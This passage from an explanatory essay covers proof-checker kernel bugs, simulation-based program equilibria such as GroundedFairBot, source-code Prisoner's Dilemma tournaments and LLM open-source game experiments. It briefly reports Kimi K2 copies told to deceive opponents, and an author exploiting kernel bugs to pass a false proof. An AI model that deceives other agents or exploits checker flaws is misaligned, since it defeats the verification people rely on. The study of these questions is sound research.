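The main defence is to check each proof with several kernels, because if two disagree, at least one is wrong. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists the standard kernel in C++, two kernels in Rust (one of them nanoda), and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. A public website runs them all on a shared collection of tests, which now includes the bug behind the Collatz disproof.

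Diverse double-compiling relies on the same principle, and both methods work only if the separately made programs don't fail together. In the August case where the kernel misjudged propositions, nanoda accepted the same false proof, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs. The Collatz disproof showed that an author who knows a bug in each kernel can exploit both at once. Each additional kernel still makes this harder, and Lean's developers believe that lean4lean never had the August bug.

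For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers also recommend comparator, a tool that checks that a submission proves the intended theorem and uses only permitted axioms. It stopped the attack fixed on 22 July. It did not stop the one fixed on 28 July, because it still relied on a kernel to check the proof.

### Why a checker can't fully certify itself

To prove that its own kernel never accepts a false theorem, a proof assistant would have to show two things. The first is that the kernel follows the rules of its formal system, which is possible in principle. The second is that those rules never lead to a contradiction, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove that about itself.

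Sozeau and colleagues dealt with this limit by assuming a property of Coq's rules that implies consistency. They wrote a checker for most of Coq's formal system and proved in Coq that it follows those rules. Their work protects against errors in implementing the rules, like Lean's in 2026, but gives no new evidence that the rules are consistent.

Another option is to use a stronger system. O'Connor proved in Coq that PA is consistent, which PA itself can't prove. In 2006 John Harrison added an axiom to the proof assistant HOL Light and used the extended system to prove that HOL Light's original rules are consistent. Later researchers built Candle, a version of HOL Light proved sound down to the machine code. Each of these results raises the same question about the system used to prove it, as with the agents that could trust only successors weaker than themselves.

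A checker's proof of its own reliability would be poor evidence. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, and a kernel with a serious enough bug could accept an invalid proof that it has no bugs.

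## Running the programs: what simulation shows and hides

A proof assistant checks reasoning about a program, but running the program is a more direct check. A researcher can run two agents against each other to test a prediction about them. An agent can also run its opponent's code to choose its own move.

### Agents that run each other

An agent that copies whatever its opponent would do is even shorter than FairBot:

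```
def MimicBot(opponent):
    return run(opponent, MimicBot.source)
```

The command `run(p, q)` runs program p with q as its opponent. MimicBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects, without proving anything. But when MimicBot meets its copy, it runs the copy, which runs MimicBot again, and so on. No run can return a move until the next one does, so the match never ends. The regress argument that gives the wrong answer for FairBot is correct for MimicBot, because a simulation has to follow the opponent's steps.

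In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published a repair, the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. With ε = 0.01, the code is:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.01:
        return C
    return run(opponent, GroundedFairBot.source)
```

When two copies meet, each run has a 1% chance of being the last in the chain, so a chain has 1/0.01 = 100 runs on average. Half of all chains end within 69 runs, and about one in 23,000 is longer than 1,000. Each player starts its own chain, so a match takes about 200 runs.

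The last run in a chain returns C, and each earlier run copies the move of the run after it. Two copies of the program therefore always cooperate, although each does so outright only 1% of the time.

Against a constant defector, GroundedFairBot cooperates by accident in 1% of matches, where it gets 0 points instead of 1. It therefore averages 0.99 points, 0.01 less than if it always defected. The defector averages 1.02 points, far less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating. Defecting only occasionally also lowers the opponent's score. An opponent that defects with probability d gains d points on average from its own defections, but GroundedFairBot defects in return with probability 0.99d, and each of those defections lowers the opponent's score by 2 points. The opponent's net loss is 0.98d points, so two GroundedFairBots are a program equilibrium. With these payoffs, the same holds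 for any ε up to one half.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) treats the chain as an imaginary repeated game. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and copying corresponds to tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move.

Like FairBot, GroundedFairBot cooperates with a constant cooperator and so misses an extra point. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan considers this a real weakness. Oesterheld replies that a program that looks like a constant cooperator may be part of a trap. Its designer could choose a program at random from a list in which the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. An opponent that exploits the constant cooperator loses the cooperation of the next program on the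 list. Oesterheld concedes that few people would submit such a list to an actual tournament, where it makes more sense to exploit constant cooperators.

### Three players and shared random numbers

With three players, an obvious extension of the repair fails. If each program simulates both of its opponents 99% of the time, each run starts 1.98 new ones on average, and after ten levels the expected number is more than 900. Because the runs tend to keep multiplying, the process has only about a 1% chance of ever stopping.

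Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below ε. If that number is at the top of the list, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the players' programs on shorter lists, with one or more numbers removed from the top. Every chain then ends at the same number, however many simulations there are. The programs can also check several imaginary rounds to find who defected first. The simulations still multiply so quickly that the average running time is infinite for small ε, but most of them are duplicates. If the computer stores and reuses each result, the average time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

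With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means more than 1 point each. This makes it possible to sustain cooperation, but it also allows lopsided results. In one equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time, so they average 1.2 and 2.4 points respectively. Oesterheld told Filan that this gives him mixed feelings about such theorems.

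Without shared random numbers, some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 alone defects, she gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates who both hire a lawyer can force a split of 9 each, but a single lawyer is useless after a defection because nobody can pay.

Suppose pirate 1 defects at random three quarters of the time. The other two run her program with their own random numbers, so each sees her defect at most three quarters of the time, independently of the other. They both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, and she averages at least 10.75 pieces. If they punish her by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on halting, this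 holds for all programs that use the others' code only by running it.

Simulation sometimes works better when only one player does it. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. If player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if that run returns $4, player 2 does best by returning $4 just three quarters of the time. This earns player 2 $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If player 1's program makes two separate runs and requires both to return $4, player 2 does best by always returning it. No loop arises, because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anything.

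### Simulation or proof?

Cooper and colleagues argue that simulation is more practical than proof. GroundedFairBot takes a few lines to write and can run an opponent that nobody understands, such as a large neural network, whereas FairBot may be unable to prove anything about it. Unlike CliqueBot, both programs ignore harmless differences in the opponent's wording. The shared-randomness version is less robust in this respect, because designers have to agree on a source of random numbers. If they choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt but no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game.

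Filan objects that simulation wastes time. A smaller ε reduces the loss against defectors but makes the chains longer, and the extra runs only pass the same move back. FairBot needs to find its proof only once. Oesterheld answers that a clever compiler could recognise two GroundedFairBots and determine, without running the chain, that it always ends in cooperation. That would be a small proof about the programs, so Filan's objection partly stands.

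Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a completed simulation is a proof of what the simulated program did. This is true of a deterministic program, but if a program acts at random, one run yields only a sample of its behaviour.

The two kinds of program can also cooperate with each other. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove about GroundedFairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move. Other combinations need an adjustment. For example, PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent would defect against a constant defector, but GroundedFairBot cooperates with a constant defector 1% of the time. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) therefore changes the requirement to proof that the opponent would defect "with high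 probability".

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 the forum LessWrong held a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. Entrants wrote their programs in the language Scheme, and each program had ten seconds to choose a move. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponent's code and acted at random.

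This looked like an embarrassing defeat for programs that read code, but a commenter then ran the whole tournament another 100 times:

| Entrant | What the program did | Tournament score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | acted at random, mostly defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | cooperated or defected with equal probability | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | the same | 36 | 32.48 |
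| selbram | tried to copy its opponent, but always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | waited nine seconds and defected, except against simple cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |

In the reruns, the original winner fell to third place and Quinn's program came first. Luck had a large effect on the original scores. Three entries that always cooperated, and so behaved identically, originally scored 24, 26 and 28, but their averages over the reruns differed by less than 0.1.

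Quinn's program did well partly by exploiting opponents that simulated it. An opponent that ran it twice took 18 seconds, exceeded the time limit and lost the point it would have earned by defecting. Cooper and colleagues' theorems don't cover such delays because they include no time limit.

Simulation is also unreliable when the opponent acts randomly. Suppose a program simulates an opponent that defects 80% of the time, then copies the simulated move. The program will cooperate in 20% of matches. But the opponent chooses its actual move independently of the simulation, so it defects in 80% of those matches. The program therefore cooperates while the opponent defects in 16% of all matches.

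Several entrants described failures that they hadn't expected:

- nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code with Scheme's `eval` command. It replaced `eval` with its own version, which lacked an optional setting that the other programs relied on.
- selbram's program cooperated only with opponents that simulated it properly. The author had expected many such opponents and a lot of mutual cooperation, but the program never cooperated with anyone.
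- One entrant tested a constant cooperator against copies of strategies from the discussion thread. It did well there, losing mainly to random programs and defectors, but the real tournament had many more of these.

In the last case, the entrant did run a test, and it was probably accurate for the opponents it included. Another entrant noticed before the deadline that their program cooperated with a program that always defects and defected against a copy of itself. The entrant thought "This is not a good sign" and submitted it anyway. The program avoided last place, but the entrant later admitted that laziness had not helped.

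### Later tournaments and language models

A follow-up in 2014 used matches of 100 rounds and let programs simulate each other during play. The organiser repeated the tournament 1,000 times, so luck mattered much less. Two of the eleven programs tied for first place. Both used simulation to look for opponents that would not punish defection, and otherwise cooperated for most of the match. The most elaborate entry, with almost 500 lines of code, never got past the first stage. When the organiser later ran it against a copy of itself, it always defected.

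Filan took part in a more recent tournament of short JavaScript programs on the prediction-market site Manifold. Entrants could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit two programs that cooperated only with a third, then bet on the third. The results of such a contest depend on how well entrants exploit its rules as well as on how good their programs are.

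Language models can now write these programs and predict their behavior. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Much stronger models have appeared since.

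The researchers found the correct answers by running each strategy for ten rounds. For deterministic strategies, this reliably shows what happens in those rounds, but a strategy that first defects in round 11 still counts as cooperative. For random strategies, the answer can depend on luck. A strategy that defects with 5% probability in each round has about a 60% chance of not defecting in ten rounds. The models were significantly less accurate on random strategies.

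In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Over ten rounds of writing, each copy read its opponent's previous program and revised its own. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The copies told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model read an opponent's program and write one in response. Their system runs the new program, then gives the model the payoffs and the results of tests for coding errors, and the model tries again. This method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents have to coordinate their movements on a grid.

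Both experiments can find a program that does well against particular opponents. A program equilibrium requires that *no* other program would do better. Finding a better program would refute this, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore describe the equilibria their models reach as approximate.

### Why small tests of FairBot mislead

Two FairBots cooperate when their proof budget k is large, but defect when it is too small for any proof to fit. Someone who believes the regress argument and tests it with small values of k, such as 1, 2 and 3, will see the bots defect every time, as the argument predicts.

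Exhaustive search can't reach the budgets where the answer changes. With 100 possible characters, a computer that checks a trillion strings per second would take about 12 days for k = 9, three years for k = 10 and 32,000 years for k = 12. But a proof has to end with the statement it proves, and "opponent cooperates with FairBot_k", as written in FairBot's code, already has 34 characters. So every budget anyone could test this way is too small. The result would be defection whether or not the regress argument was right, so the test provides no evidence about large budgets.

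Running FairBot against a program that always cooperates is a simple control that would reveal the problem. If FairBot's budget is too small, it defects even there, where cooperation is easy to prove, so its defection against another FairBot isn't evidence for the regress argument.

For other programs, the same kind of test gives a wrong answer that is more dangerous. Two CUPODs cooperate in every small test but defect when the budget is large, so they would look safe until someone gave them more computing power. DIMCID also cooperates with a constant cooperator when its budget is small, so if Critch and colleagues had checked their mistaken "easy" example by running it, they would have seen the result they expected.

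A program that tries promising proofs first could work with a much larger budget. If it finds a proof of at most k characters that two FairBots cooperate, they do cooperate when their budget is k. If it stops without finding one, a proof may still exist among those it didn't try. Writing such a program also requires a good idea of what the proof looks like, so for large budgets researchers rely on theorems, such as those that Duclaux and colleagues checked in Lean.

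Duclaux and colleagues do run experiments on a different question: which kinds of program spread through a population when successful ones become more common. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more they cooperated.

### Which errors a run exposes

Running a program is a good way to find faults in its code, because the computer executes what the author wrote, including parts that a mathematical description leaves out. nshepperd's program would have crashed in any trial against an opponent that used `eval` in the ordinary way. But the trial has to include the input that triggers the fault. Thompson's compiler behaved normally on almost every program, and Cox saw the back door work because he knew which two programs to compile.

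A run can also suggest that a program will never stop, but it can't prove it. After ten seconds, two MimicBots look the same as two GroundedFairBots with an unlucky chain, because neither pair has returned a move. Only the code shows that the MimicBots will run forever and that the GroundedFairBots will almost certainly finish.

Wrong predictions about a particular case are the easiest to catch by simulation. For example, under two weeks of computing will show that FairBot does not cooperate with a constant cooperator at a budget of nine characters. This result applies only to that budget and that opponent, and extending it to others requires an argument about why the program acted as it did.

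A table of moves doesn't supply that argument. A commenter who read the code of the last-placed program in the 2013 tournament found that it cooperated with selbram's program, which always defected, because that program's text contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a plain constant defector, but for an unrelated reason, which was that the defector's text contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". From the moves alone, one might conclude that it simply cooperated with defectors.
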